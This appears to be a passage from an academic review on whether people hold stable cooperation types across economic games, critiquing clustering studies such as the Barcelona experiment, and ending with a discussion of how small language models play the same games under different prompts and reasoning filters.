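Some errors work in the opposite direction and inflate the correlation. The formula assumes that errors in one game are unrelated to errors in the next, but a good mood or a wish to look consistent can affect a whole session. Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, reduced this problem by leaving several months between any two games, longer than a passing mood would last. The same people played two Prisoner's Dilemmas, both roles of a trust game, a dictator game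 and a "faith game", in which a player chooses between a fixed sum and whatever a dictator has decided to give. Their behaviour was still strongly consistent from game to game.

### Stability over weeks and months

McAuliffe and colleagues retested 200 of their participants at least a week later. Scores on the same measures correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 between the two sessions, although the average share participants gave as dictators fell from 36% to 29%.

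Adding up many choices gives steadier scores. In *Personality accounts for stable preferences and expectations* (Brocklebank, Lewis and Bates, 2011), 67 students played 12 small real-money games twice, two weeks apart. Total scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.84. The total included six guesses about what other players would do, so the stable score reflected a mixture of generosity and optimism about others.

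There is less evidence over longer periods. Reigstad and colleagues grouped people by their first-wave choices and measured how much they cooperated about four months later, in partly different games. Norwegians who had given nothing in both first-wave games cooperated at a rate of about 30% in the second wave, compared with about 50% for those who had given something but not everything and about 60% for those who had given everything. The American data from Peysakhovich and colleagues are similar, except that people who had given nothing cooperated at 21%. The groups stayed in the same order in both countries, but the extreme groups moved much closer to the middle, as one would expect if many extreme first choices were partly accidental.

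They also computed a stability score for each person, equal to one minus the absolute difference between average cooperation in the two waves. About 71% of people scored above 0.67, which the researchers count as high stability, but 55% would do so if everyone picked a number between 0 and 1 at random in each wave. A correlation is more informative, and the Norwegian data include one that comes close to a retest. Giving in the first wave's dictator game correlated at 0.25 with giving in the second wave's, which included a threat of punishment. The threat probably lowered the correlation, but 0.25 is still modest for two dictator games four months apart.

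### A theory that fits the group and misses the person

A theory of motive such as the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts more than a positive correlation between games, because it implies what someone with a given dislike of inequality should do in each game. Blanco and colleagues tested the model by having 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, play four games without learning any results until the end. They analysed the 61 people whose choices were orderly enough to estimate both of the model's parameters.

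The lowest offer a person would accept in a £20 ultimatum game gave their α, the dislike of being behind. Their β, the dislike of being ahead, came from a series of choices between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and both getting the same amount, which varied from nothing to £20 each. Someone who switches to equality at about £12 each would give up £8 to remove a gap of £20, so their β is about 8/20, or 0.4. Contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, α and β were uncorrelated, and 23 of the 61 people had a β larger than their α.

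The parameters imply choices in the other games. In the public goods game, for instance, contributing £1 cost the contributor 30 pence and reduced inequality in their favour by at most £1, so people with β below 0.3 should have contributed nothing.

| Predicted choice | People who should make it | People who made it | Among those who should | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 (β > 0.5) | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
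| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 (β < 0.3) | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate when moving first in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 30 (α < 0.52) | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the other player has cooperated | 20 (β < 0.3) | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

(In the first two rows the model also allows the others to make the predicted choice, depending on their beliefs. The third row assumes that players know how β varies among the others.)

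In the first three rows, the difference between the number of people predicted to make the choice and the number who made it could be due to chance. An economist who had measured the parameters in one sample and observed the games in another would have counted this as a success. But the people who made the choice were largely not the ones predicted to make it. Twenty people were predicted to contribute nothing and 17 did, but only seven people were in both groups, and five or six would be expected if β were unrelated to contributions. Comparing totals doesn't reveal this mismatch, because a person who behaves more generously than predicted can offset another who behaves less generously.

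The last row has the opposite problem. The model's prediction of how many people defect is badly wrong, but people it predicts are more likely to defect did so more often (80% of those with a low β, compared with 54% of the rest). Accurate predictions about groups therefore don't guarantee accurate predictions about individuals, or vice versa.

Blanco and colleagues think the inequality-aversion model predicts group behaviour well because it can capture the effects of different motives in different games. A generous ultimatum offer might come from fear of rejection, and a contribution to the public good from hope that the other player will contribute too. A dislike of inequality can produce the same choices, but the two motives barely correlate within a person.

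Noise must explain some of the failure, because each person played each game only once and 61 people is a small sample, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Cooperating in response to cooperation correlated at 0.49 with ultimatum offers and at 0.41 with public goods contributions. The choices used to measure β correlated with both at only 0.13. Unless the β measure was much noisier than the single decision to reciprocate, it captured something less relevant to these games.

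People's choices in the experiment were correlated across games. Nine people offered half, contributed at least half their money and cooperated in both roles of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while eleven did none of these things. If the four choices had been independent, about eight people in total would have shown one of these two patterns, instead of 20.

### Predicting cooperation from social value orientation

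Social value orientation is the obvious candidate for a motive that carries over from game to game. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation and cooperation. If half of people were prosocial and half cooperated, this correlation would mean that 65% of the prosocial people cooperated and 35% of the others did.

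The correlation was 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants and 0.23 in those that did. When no money is at stake, people can both describe themselves as generous and act generously at no cost, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. It is also close to the 0.239 that Murphy and colleagues found with their slider. The correlation was higher in games where players give to a common pool (0.29) than in games where they take from one (0.22). It did not clearly differ between one-off and repeated games in the direction that Balliet and colleagues had expected.

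If the test has a reliability of 0.9 and the single choice a reliability of 0.5, correcting for noise raises an observed correlation of 0.23 only to about 0.34. Even a fixed concern for others wouldn't produce a perfect correlation, since choices also depend on payoffs and expectations. Prosocial people tend to expect more cooperation, so values may influence choices partly through beliefs, a possibility Pletzer et al. (2018) examined in a meta-analysis.

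### How much the games have in common

Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) had people play seven games and found that their choices correlated at 0.22 on average across games. They squared this figure and concluded that choices in one game explain less than 5% of the variation in another. McAuliffe and colleagues object that the correlation should not be squared, and that a common disposition accounts for 22% of the variation in each game.

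Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. If a shared disposition accounts for 22% of the variance in every game, then any two games correlate at 0.22, and each game correlates with the disposition itself at √0.22, or about 0.47. A person's choice in one game still explains less than 5% of the variance in another. The 22% figure also depends on a single disposition producing all the correlations, which the correlations alone cannot prove.

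A few games aren't enough to measure well what a person's choices have in common across games. If games correlate at r on average, the average score over k of them has a reliability of kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. At r = 0.22, seven games give a reliability of 0.66, and a researcher would need about 14 to reach 0.8.

Claessens and colleagues and Rostovtseva and colleagues each studied nine decisions and found two dimensions that explained 41% of the variance. That figure needs a baseline, because any two of nine completely unrelated decisions would account for 22%. When Rostovtseva and colleagues included one more decision, the offer in the ultimatum game, their second dimension changed considerably. The number and meaning of the dimensions therefore depend partly on which games the researchers chose.

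In games about giving and trust, a shared component seems to account for roughly a fifth of the variance in single decisions and about half in scores with less noise. This component may reflect people's expectations of others as well as their generosity. In the experiment by Blanco and colleagues, people who reciprocated cooperation were also more likely to cooperate when moving first (a correlation of 0.43), which inequity aversion gives no reason to expect. A better explanation is that people expect others to behave as they do, so someone who would return a favour is also more willing to risk offering one. Blanco and colleagues mention a separate experiment with questions about beliefs that mainly supports this explanation. Yamagishi and colleagues also found that people's expectations and their own behaviour were consistent across games.

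Much of the remaining variation is also stable. McAuliffe and colleagues found that a single factor fitted all 18 decisions badly, and they needed a separate factor for each kind of decision. Two people who are equally cooperative overall could therefore differ reliably in how much they give and how much they trust.

Some of the remaining inconsistency is harder to remove. *Cooperation in public goods games* (Mullett, McDonald and Brown, 2019) compared public goods games with two-action dilemmas that had matching incentives. Subjects moved second, so they didn't have to guess what the other player would do. Their average cooperation in one task predicted their average cooperation in the other, but 28% of responses clearly reversed the preference the same person had shown in the matching task.

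A player's overall level of cooperation also can't distinguish optimists from pessimists, who cooperate equally often but in different games. Researchers can tell them apart only by comparing players' whole patterns of choices, as they do when they cluster players into types.

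## Sorting people into types by clustering their choices

A clustering algorithm groups people by how similar their choices are, and the researcher doesn't have to define the groups beforehand. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues applied one to the choices of 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014. They reported four types, which together covered 88% of the players.

### The Barcelona experiment

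People played on tablets over two days, in 45 sessions of up to about 25 players. They were 31 years old on average, and nearly two-thirds were male. After a short tutorial, each person played 13 to 18 rounds without knowing how many there would be.

In every round, the software gave each player a new anonymous partner and a new payoff table. T could be any whole number from 5 to 15 and S any whole number from 0 to 10, giving 11 × 11 = 121 possible games. Two randomly chosen colours stood for cooperating and defecting. Players had 40 seconds to choose and saw the result before the next round. Every 40 points earned a ticket in a lottery for four €50 shopping coupons. Most players earned only a few tickets, so the stakes were low.

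The researchers collected 8,366 decisions, about 15 per person.

| Game | Cooperation in Barcelona | Cooperation in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 80% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt | 46% | 50% |
| Snowdrift | 40% | 50% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 29% | 0% |
| All 121 games | 49% | 50% |

(The equilibrium figures are averages over the payoffs in the grid, for equilibria in which both players use the same strategy.)

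The close match in the last row is misleading because people cooperated too much in the Prisoner's Dilemma and too little in the other games, so the errors cancelled out. The averages also don't show who cooperated. A rate of 46% in the Stag Hunt could mean that about half the players always cooperate, or that everyone cooperates about half the time.

### How the clustering works

The researchers first represented each person by four numbers, their rates of cooperation in Harmony, Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone with the rates (1, 0, 0.75, 0) always cooperated in Harmony, cooperated in three-quarters of their Stag Hunts and never cooperated in Snowdrift or the Prisoner's Dilemma. These numbers are coordinates in a four-dimensional space, where people who play alike are close together.

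They then used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k groups, with k chosen by the researcher:

1. Place k centres in the space, usually at random.
2. Assign each person to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nobody changes group.

The result can depend on where the centres start, so the researchers ran the algorithm 200 times for each value of k from 2 to 20.

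K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the data contain none. To choose k, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues used the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares how spread out the clusters are with how far apart they are. Let d<sub>i</sub> be the average distance between the members of cluster i and its centre, and let D<sub>ij</sub> be the distance between the centres of clusters i and j. Then

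DB = (1/k) · Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j≠i</sub> [(d<sub>i</sub> + d<sub>j</sub>) / D<sub>ij</sub>]

For each cluster, the formula finds the other cluster that is hardest to tell apart from it, then averages the ratios for these pairs. Lower values are better. If the members of two clusters are on average 0.4 from their own centres, the ratio is 0.57 when the centres are 1.41 apart and 1.6 when they are 0.5 apart.

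In the supplement to their paper, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues report that the index was lowest at "5 or 6" clusters. They chose five because the index varied much less from run to run with five than with six. This is a sensible reason, but the number of types was still partly a matter of judgement.

### Four rules and a remainder

To interpret the clusters, the researchers plotted how often each group cooperated in each of the 121 games and looked for a simple rule that would produce a similar pattern.

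| Type | Share of players | Cooperates when | Ideal rates (Harmony, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt, Prisoner's Dilemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S is at least T | 0.76, 0, 0, 0 |
| Pessimist | 21% | S is greater than P | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Optimist | 20% | R is greater than T | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Trustful | 17% | always | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Undefined | 12% | about half the time, in any game | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

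The Envious rule is the least obvious. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets S and the other gets T, so if S is at least T, cooperating never leaves the player behind. This is true of 19 of the 25 Harmony games on the grid, which gives the 0.76. In the other six, the Envious player defects even though defecting earns them fewer points. With T = 9 and S = 6, for example, cooperating earns one point more than defecting whatever the other player does (10 instead of 9, or 6 instead of 5), but the player risks finishing with 6 points to the other's 9.

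K-means used only one Harmony rate per person, so it had no information about this boundary. The boundary appeared only when the researchers plotted the individual games. This is good evidence that the Envious rule describes something real about the group's behaviour and wasn't produced by the clustering.

### Classifying one player

Once there are centres, a researcher can assign a new player to a type by measuring distances. The distance between two players is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their rates. Take the player with rates of 1, 0, 0.75 and 0. This player differs from the ideal Optimist only in the Stag Hunt, by 0.25, so the distance is 0.25. From the ideal Envious player, the distance is

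√[(1 − 0.76)² + (0.75 − 0)²] ≈ 0.79.

The distances from the other ideal players are 0.90 (Undefined), 1.25 (Pessimist) and 1.44 (Trustful), so this player is an Optimist.

The ideal points stand in for the centres that k-means fitted. A fitted centre is usually less extreme than an ideal point because it is an average of real players, who don't follow any rule perfectly. The substitution makes little difference for this player, who is close to one type, but it could change the classification of someone near a boundary.

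### The missing rational player

None of the groups was purely rational and self-interested, according to Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues. A player who was would make the dominant choice in Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the ideal Optimist and Pessimist do. In the other two games, that player's choice would depend on both the payoffs and what they expected the other player to do.

But this method could easily miss self-interested players. Someone who cares only about points and thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect should cooperate whenever T − S is less than 5. This is true in all the Harmony games, none of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and about half of each of the others. Their cooperation rates would be roughly (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which is equally far (0.71) from the ideal Optimist, Pessimist and Undefined player, so which of the three groups they were put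 in would depend on small chance differences.

If there had been many self-interested players, they would probably have formed their own cluster. The researchers looked for a group that gave the best reply to random play and found none, which they count as evidence against level-k and cognitive hierarchy theories. But a few dozen self-interested players could be spread across the other groups unnoticed.

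### How the researchers tested the clusters

Since nobody knows the players' true types, the researchers could only check whether the clusters were robust.

The researchers first compared the real data with shuffled data, which they made by pooling all 8,366 choices and replacing each person's choices with random draws from the pool. In the shuffled data, the Davies–Bouldin index kept falling as the number of clusters rose and had no minimum around five. This suggests that the minimum in the real data reflects some structure.

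This test was rather easy to pass. Drawing choices from one pool removes the differences between games as well as those between people, so the shuffled players cooperate about 49% of the time in both Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table of cooperation rates already rules out such a population. A harder test would shuffle choices only among people who faced the same kind of game, which would preserve the cooperation rates of 80% and 29% and remove only the differences between people.

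They also repeated the analysis after leaving out players at random. The best number of clusters stayed around five until they had removed more than 300 people, or 55% of the sample. Removing everyone's first two rounds, when people were still learning how the experiment worked, made the minimum at five clearer.

Finally, they checked whether repeated runs of k-means put the same people together, using normalised mutual information. This score is 1 if two runs produce identical groups, and 0 if knowing someone's group in one run doesn't help predict their group in the other. Over 2,000 runs, the average was 0.97 for the real data and 0.59 for the shuffled data.

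A score of 0.97 means that the algorithm gives stable results when rerun on the same data. It doesn't measure whether players behave consistently over time, since the first day's score would be the same even if every player had come back the next day and behaved completely differently.

### Three choices per game

There is little data on each person. Of the 121 games, 21 lie on the lines where T equals R or S equals P, and the other 100 divide equally into the four types. Someone who plays 15 or 16 rounds therefore makes just over three choices in each type on average, and about one person in ten will miss at least one type. If a player's true rate is 50%, an estimate from three choices has a standard error of 29 percentage points.

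One choice can change a person's type. Someone who always cooperates in Harmony and always defects in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma might play three Stag Hunts. They are closest to the ideal Optimist if they cooperate in two of the three, and to the ideal Envious player if they cooperate in only one. An Optimist who cooperates 80% of the time in Stag Hunts has about a 10% chance of cooperating in one or none of the three.

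People often change their choices even when the game stays the same. In *Sex differences in cooperativeness*, 194 people in southern Siberia played four Prisoner's Dilemmas with different partners, and only 39% made the same choice every time. They were still far more consistent than chance, since only about 13% would have made the same choice every time if everyone had cooperated at random at the overall rate of 45%.

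The Barcelona data also allow a rough estimate of how often people departed from their type's strategy. The researchers measured each player's risk aversion by adding their cooperative choices in Snowdrift to their defections in the Stag Hunt, then dividing by their total number of choices in the two games. A perfect Optimist would score 0 and a perfect Pessimist 1. In practice, Optimists averaged 0.32 and Pessimists 0.73.

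Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues take these scores as a sign that Optimists accept risk and Pessimists avoid it. But k-means had separated the two groups partly by these choices, so the scores were bound to differ. The scores are more useful for measuring how often people broke their own type's rule. In these two games, Optimists broke theirs in about 32% of their choices and Pessimists in about 27%, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. At these rates, the paper's claim that subjects conform to the types "with a large degree of consistency" seems too strong.

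The researchers report a better fit when they compare whole groups. They simulated players who followed the rules exactly and compared their cooperation with that of real players in the 121 games. The average difference was 1.39 standard deviations for the whole population and 1.12 to 2.14 for the separate groups. They consider this good agreement because most of these figures are below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. But that threshold applies to a single comparison. If the differences came only from sampling error, their average size over many games should be about 0.8.

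Each person also took part in only one session, and the researchers didn't use anyone's type to predict a choice that had been left out of the clustering. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues have published every decision with its round number and values of S and T, so anyone could classify people by their odd-numbered rounds and check whether they stay in the same group in the even-numbered ones, or classify them by their choices in three games and predict their choices in the fourth. Those tests would give much better evidence about whether people have types than more runs of k-means would, but finding out whether the types last would require a second session.

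### What the names add

The types are named after motives, but the data consist only of choices. The researchers acknowledge this in places, suggesting that Envious players may be driven by envy, concern for status or lack of trust, and explaining that they chose the name Trustful because they had no clear explanation of that group's behaviour.

"Trustful" is a questionable name. Trust can explain why a selfish player cooperates in the Stag Hunt, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. People who cooperate there must care about something besides their own points, or have misunderstood the game.

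Misunderstanding may also explain why some players fell into the Envious group. Cooperating is the dominant strategy in Harmony, so an Envious player who defects there either cares about not falling behind or hasn't understood the payoffs. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues conclude from this group's behaviour that it is hard to make people understand when they are in a win-win situation.

In *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others' behavior*, Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues (2026) use the same four games with R = 10 and P = 5, but call the Optimist's rule "greed" and the Pessimist's rule "risk aversion". Calling someone greedy rather than optimistic would lead to a different prediction about how they behave in, say, a dictator game, where no other player's choice affects the outcome, but the rule by itself supports neither prediction.

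### Types or a continuum

*Citizen Science practices for Computational Social Sciences research* (2015), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the team distinguished five phenotypes "without making any assumption". The team had no theory of what the types would be, but it did make assumptions when it chose to describe people by four averages, measure similarity by straight-line distance, and prefer compact, well-separated groups.

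K-means will also divide a smooth cloud of points into groups, and the Barcelona types look rather like pieces of one. Each ideal player can be described by two scores, their average cooperation over the four games and their cooperation in the Stag Hunt minus their cooperation in Snowdrift:

| Type | Average cooperation | Stag Hunt minus Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 0.19 | 0 |
| Trustful | 1 | 0 |
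| Optimist | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pessimist | 0.5 | −1 |
| Undefined | 0.5 | 0 |

On a graph of these scores, four types would lie around the edge and the Undefined players in the middle. If people varied smoothly on both scores, an algorithm that had to make five groups could easily divide them in this way. The minimum in the Davies–Bouldin index is some evidence against smooth variation, but the researchers compared it only with shuffled data, not with simulated players who vary smoothly.

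The researchers also found that the population's cooperation rate depends almost entirely on S − T. The rate is low when T is much larger than S and rises steadily as S approaches and then exceeds T. A simulated mixture of the five groups reproduces this pattern, and the researchers regard the match as further confirmation of the types. The match isn't strong evidence, because a population with no types could produce the same curve if everyone's chance of cooperating rose gradually with S − T.

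Whether types or continuous scores are better depends partly on the purpose. A type is easy to remember and can be used directly as a rule for a new payoff table. A score keeps differences that a type discards, such as that between an Optimist who never cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and one who cooperates a third of the time. For prediction, the fair test is to fit both to the same choices and compare how well they predict new ones.

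### Looking for the types elsewhere

Vigil-Escalera and colleagues provide a partial replication, although that was not their main aim. They had 127 Dutch people aged 10 to 20 play each of the four games once, and compared their choices with the patterns expected from four motives. Twenty people matched the pattern for risk aversion, 16 matched greed, 16 matched maximising expected earnings and 12 matched cooperativeness. The other 63 matched none.

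The large unmatched group counts less against the types than it seems to, because the four motives did not include envy, the most common type in Barcelona. The matches are also weaker evidence for the types than they seem. If people had no types and cooperated in each game at the Barcelona rates, with each choice independent of the others, about 16% would show the Optimist pattern and 12% the Pessimist pattern, for a total of 28%. In the Dutch sample, 36 of 127 people, also 28%, showed one or the other. The comparison is rough because the adolescents' own cooperation rates may have been different, but it illustrates that one choice per game can establish little about a person's type.

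In their main task, the same adolescents watched computer-controlled players and predicted their choices. Their predictions were right 74.5% of the time for players who followed the greed or risk-aversion rule, and 42.4% for players who did the reverse. People evidently expect others to behave somewhat like Optimists or Pessimists. This suggests the rules are familiar from ordinary life, although people can share a wrong expectation.

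*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* looks for similar types in public goods games with as many as 1,000 players. A different clustering method produced three clusters: low contributors, people who roughly followed the average, and high contributors. All three appeared in games with 100 players and with 1,000, but in different proportions. Individuals varied so much within each cluster that the researchers advise treating the types as a general trend. Because the study used only one game, it also couldn't have distinguished Optimists from Pessimists.

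Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, started instead from the theory that people weigh others' payoffs and respond to others' kindness or unkindness, and estimated how strongly each of several types does so. Like the Barcelona researchers, they found no purely selfish type. Their types were stable and predicted behaviour in other games, which makes their study better evidence for lasting types than the Barcelona experiment. It doesn't confirm the Barcelona types, because Bruhin and colleagues sorted people by social preferences rather than by rules for reading a payoff table.

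### Describing people with type vectors

In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) describe each person by several graded traits. They give a language model a profile such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and ask it to play a game. They try many profiles and, for each human player, keep the one whose choices come closest to that person's. That profile is the person's type vector. The study is about the people and uses the model only to turn traits into choices.

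The researchers used five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Each trait had five levels, which gives 3,125 possible profiles. They fitted these profiles to 1,734 people who had played at least five of ten roles in the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and other games on a classroom platform. With no profile, the model's choices differed from those of the median person by 28.8% of the range of possible choices. Profiles with one trait reduced this difference to 13.2%, and adding more than three traits helped little. At a tolerance of 10%, 448 people, about a quarter, matched no profile.

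A close fit is unsurprising here, because these people made only about five choices each and the researchers could pick from thousands of vectors. The researchers also tried traits that should have nothing to do with the games, such as a liking for the colour orange or how much milk a person takes in coffee. Even one of these improved the fit substantially, since any trait that makes the model's choices vary gives more chances of a match. Sets of two or more economic traits did better than sets of irrelevant ones, so the words do matter. But Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that "altruism" in a prompt corresponds to altruism in a person.

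The method allows people to differ by degrees, but the researchers report that the best-fitting vectors form fewer than a dozen clusters. They base this on a two-dimensional map of the five traits, and such maps can make groups look more separate than they are. Each trait is also scored as a whole number from 1 to 5, so people couldn't have spread out smoothly. The largest cluster, labelled "Moderate", is near the middle of the scale on every trait, as one might expect if many people don't have an extreme type.

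Jackson and colleagues tested their vectors on unseen games by fitting each person's vector without one game, then using it to predict that person's choice in the missing game. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the missing game. Using a randomly selected person's choice as the prediction gave an error 1.43 times the model's, and guessing at random gave an error 1.73 times the model's.

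The comparison doesn't establish that the type vectors captured differences between people, although they did well considering that they used no data from the missing game. Guessing the median choice for everyone is a better strategy than guessing a random person's choice. It would reduce the error from 1.43 to between 1.01 and 1.07 if choices followed a bell curve or were spread evenly over the range, which is slightly better than the type vectors. Real choices in these games bunch at particular numbers, so the true figure could be higher or lower. To show that a person's type carries over to a new game, the vectors would have to beat a prediction that treats everyone the same.

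## Language models playing the same dyadic games

The researchers in Barcelona sorted people, each of whom had made about 15 choices. When a language model plays the same games, it is less obvious what to sort. The counterpart of a person could be one sampled answer, a model version such as Llama-3.1-8B, a model with a particular prompt, or a character the model is prompted to play, and a "type" means something different in each case.

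### What counts as one player

Sampled answers are the least suitable choice for identifying types. Suppose a model plays a Stag Hunt and a Snowdrift game 20 times each and cooperates in half the runs of both. A group of ten Optimists and ten Pessimists would produce the same two rates, but everyone in that group who cooperates in the Stag Hunt defects in Snowdrift, and this link between the games is what makes them types. Each of the model's runs starts a new conversation, so nothing connects the third run of one game with the third run of the other. Pairing them up would give a correlation of about zero for any model. Even 1,000 runs would only measure one player's habits more precisely.

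Repeated answers are often nearly identical. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models each of 278 high-stakes scenarios five times, and 92% of the answers matched the majority choice. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe an early experiment by Horton in which a version of GPT-3, with no instructions about what to value, always chose the division with the largest total. Matching the spread of human choices required prompting 52% of the simulated players to be selfish, 32% to favour the largest total and 15% to dislike inequality.

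Prompts can also make one model behave like many players. In *NetworkGames* (2025), a small Llama model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas under 16 personality descriptions. Under some, it exploited cooperative partners, and under others it kept cooperating with partners who exploited it. If each persona counts as an individual, this one model provides 16, and any types among them depend on how the model interprets the descriptions.

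A model version is a more natural counterpart of a person, but researchers often report results under a family name, which can cover models that play very differently. Alibaba's Qwen family is an example. Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B played close to the Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated in every round, while people cooperated in 56% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Two Qwen3 models scored 0.13 and 0.27 in the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios of Cobben and colleagues, where 1 means always cooperating. The studies used different prompts as well as different versions, so it is unclear which matters more.

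To predict how a deployed system will behave, one needs to know the strategic type that its model version shows under the prompt it will run with. The claim that the model itself has a disposition is stronger, because it requires the same pattern to appear under many different prompts.

### Three small models on the Barcelona grid

Cera Palatsi and colleagues ran three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on all 121 Barcelona games, 20 times each. The models are small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model made 2,420 choices, far more than any human player, so the researchers could examine its pattern of choices in much finer detail.

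The researchers mapped how often each model cooperated at every combination of T and S, then compared each map with the human map and a map of equilibrium play.

| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with human map | Typical gap from human map | Correlation with equilibrium map | Typical gap from equilibrium map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points | 0.77 | 30 points |
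| Mistral | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points | 0.60 | 43 points |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points | 0.93 | 19 points |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points | – | – |

(The typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference between two maps, in percentage points of cooperation.)

Llama's map was the most like the human one, with a high correlation of 0.89. Llama cooperated often when S was at least T, and less often when T was greater than R. As a baseline, equilibrium play correlates with the human map at 0.78 (last row), although none of the human groups followed it. Any player who cooperates more as S rises and T falls will probably correlate fairly highly with the human map.

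Mistral cooperated less when T was greater than R, which Cera Palatsi and colleagues compare with the Optimist's rule. An Optimist would always defect in those games, but Mistral still cooperated in many of them. It cooperated 72% of the time overall, and T is at most 10, the value of R, in 6/11 of the games. Even if Mistral had cooperated every time in those, it must have cooperated about 39% of the time in the others.

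The researchers also had Llama play 320 new games, extending both T and S to range from 0 to 20, for a total of 441. People had not played the new games, so Llama's choices in them are predictions about human behaviour. The researchers preregistered a human experiment to test these predictions.

### From random-looking answers to human-like ones

Llama's human-like pattern did not appear when the researchers simply asked for a choice. They tried four methods, each more elaborate than the last:

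1. The model gave only the letter of its choice. Llama's cooperation looked almost random.
2. The model wrote a long answer, and Qwen extracted the letter from it. Llama began to cooperate more in Harmony.
3. The prompt added reasoning steps for the model to follow. Llama now cooperated more when S was at least T and less when T was greater than R.
4. Qwen also checked the reasoning for errors, and the model had to play again if Qwen found any. Llama's map now closely resembled the human one.

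Qwen's map had a visible pattern even with single letters, while Mistral's had none until the third method. A researcher who stopped at the first method might have put Llama in the Undefined group.

It is reasonable to let a model reason before it chooses, and Qwen extracted the choices accurately, identifying the right letter in 97% of a sample that the researchers had labelled by hand. The selection of prompts is more of a problem, because Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried several versions of the reasoning steps and kept the one that made Llama and Mistral cooperate most in games where S was at least T. They chose the wording of the error check by the same standard. They reasoned that cooperation is the only sensible choice in those games, but their standard left out six Harmony games where S is less than T and cooperation is also dominant. The human map shows the most cooperation in the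 region they used, so some of the models' resemblance to it may come from the tuning.

The reasoning steps could also have produced the boundary at S = T more directly. They told the model to group the outcomes by its own choice and compare the payoffs in each group. With T = 6 and S = 8, cooperating earns 10 or 8 and defecting earns 6 or 5, so cooperation is plainly better. With T = 8 and S = 7, cooperating earns 10 or 7 and defecting earns 8 or 5. These ranges overlap, and the model has to consider each of the other player's actions separately to find that cooperation still earns more. On the Barcelona grid, the worst result of cooperating is at least as good as the best result of defecting exactly when S is at least T. A player who doesn't care about the other's score, but cooperates only when it is plainly better, would therefore follow the same rule as an Envious player. (This could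 also be true of some of the people in the Envious group.)

The extended grid separates the two explanations, and neither fits all of Llama's choices. When both T and S were below 5, an Envious player would still cooperate whenever S was at least T, but Llama's choices looked random. When T was above 10 and S was higher than T, the ranges overlapped again, yet Llama kept cooperating.

The error check may have influenced the results too. Its instructions included three examples of good reasoning, all ending in the dominant choice. None showed a player cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma out of concern for the other player, and Qwen might have rejected some answers of that kind as illogical. When no answer to a game could pass, the researchers switched the check off for that game, and up to a quarter of the answers to some games went unchecked. Cera Palatsi and colleagues compare the check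 to the attention checks in human surveys, but nobody made the Barcelona players redo answers that rested on faulty reasoning, so the human map includes the kind of mistakes that the check was meant to remove from the models' answers.

Even so, the method can't explain the whole result. The same prompt and filter produced very different maps for the three models, so the models do differ, at least under this procedure.

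### An instruction against envy

Cera Palatsi and colleagues told the models in the prompt that each player's prize depended only on their own points, and that the difference in points "has no effect on the prize". They added this because in early trials the models often treated the games as contests, defecting even in Harmony to beat the other player.

Envious players defect in Harmony to avoid falling behind, and they were the largest group in Barcelona. The added statement is accurate, since the Barcelona players also earned lottery tickets for their own points alone, but it discourages behaviour that the human study classified as a type. Cera Palatsi and colleagues treated this behaviour as a misunderstanding. It may have been, but Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues could have said the same of many Envious people. The final experiment therefore can't show whether any of these models would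 have been Envious without the added statement, and the early trials suggest that some might have been.

### Why matching a crowd is not having a type

The human map averages over people who followed different rules, while each of Llama's rates comes from one model whose answers to the same question vary between runs. The two maps can therefore match even if Llama follows none of those rules.

A model that matched the human averages exactly would belong with the Undefined players, for whom the researchers found no rule. Treated as one player's rates, the Barcelona averages for the four games are 0.38 from the ideal Undefined player, 0.68 from the ideal Envious player, and further from the other types.

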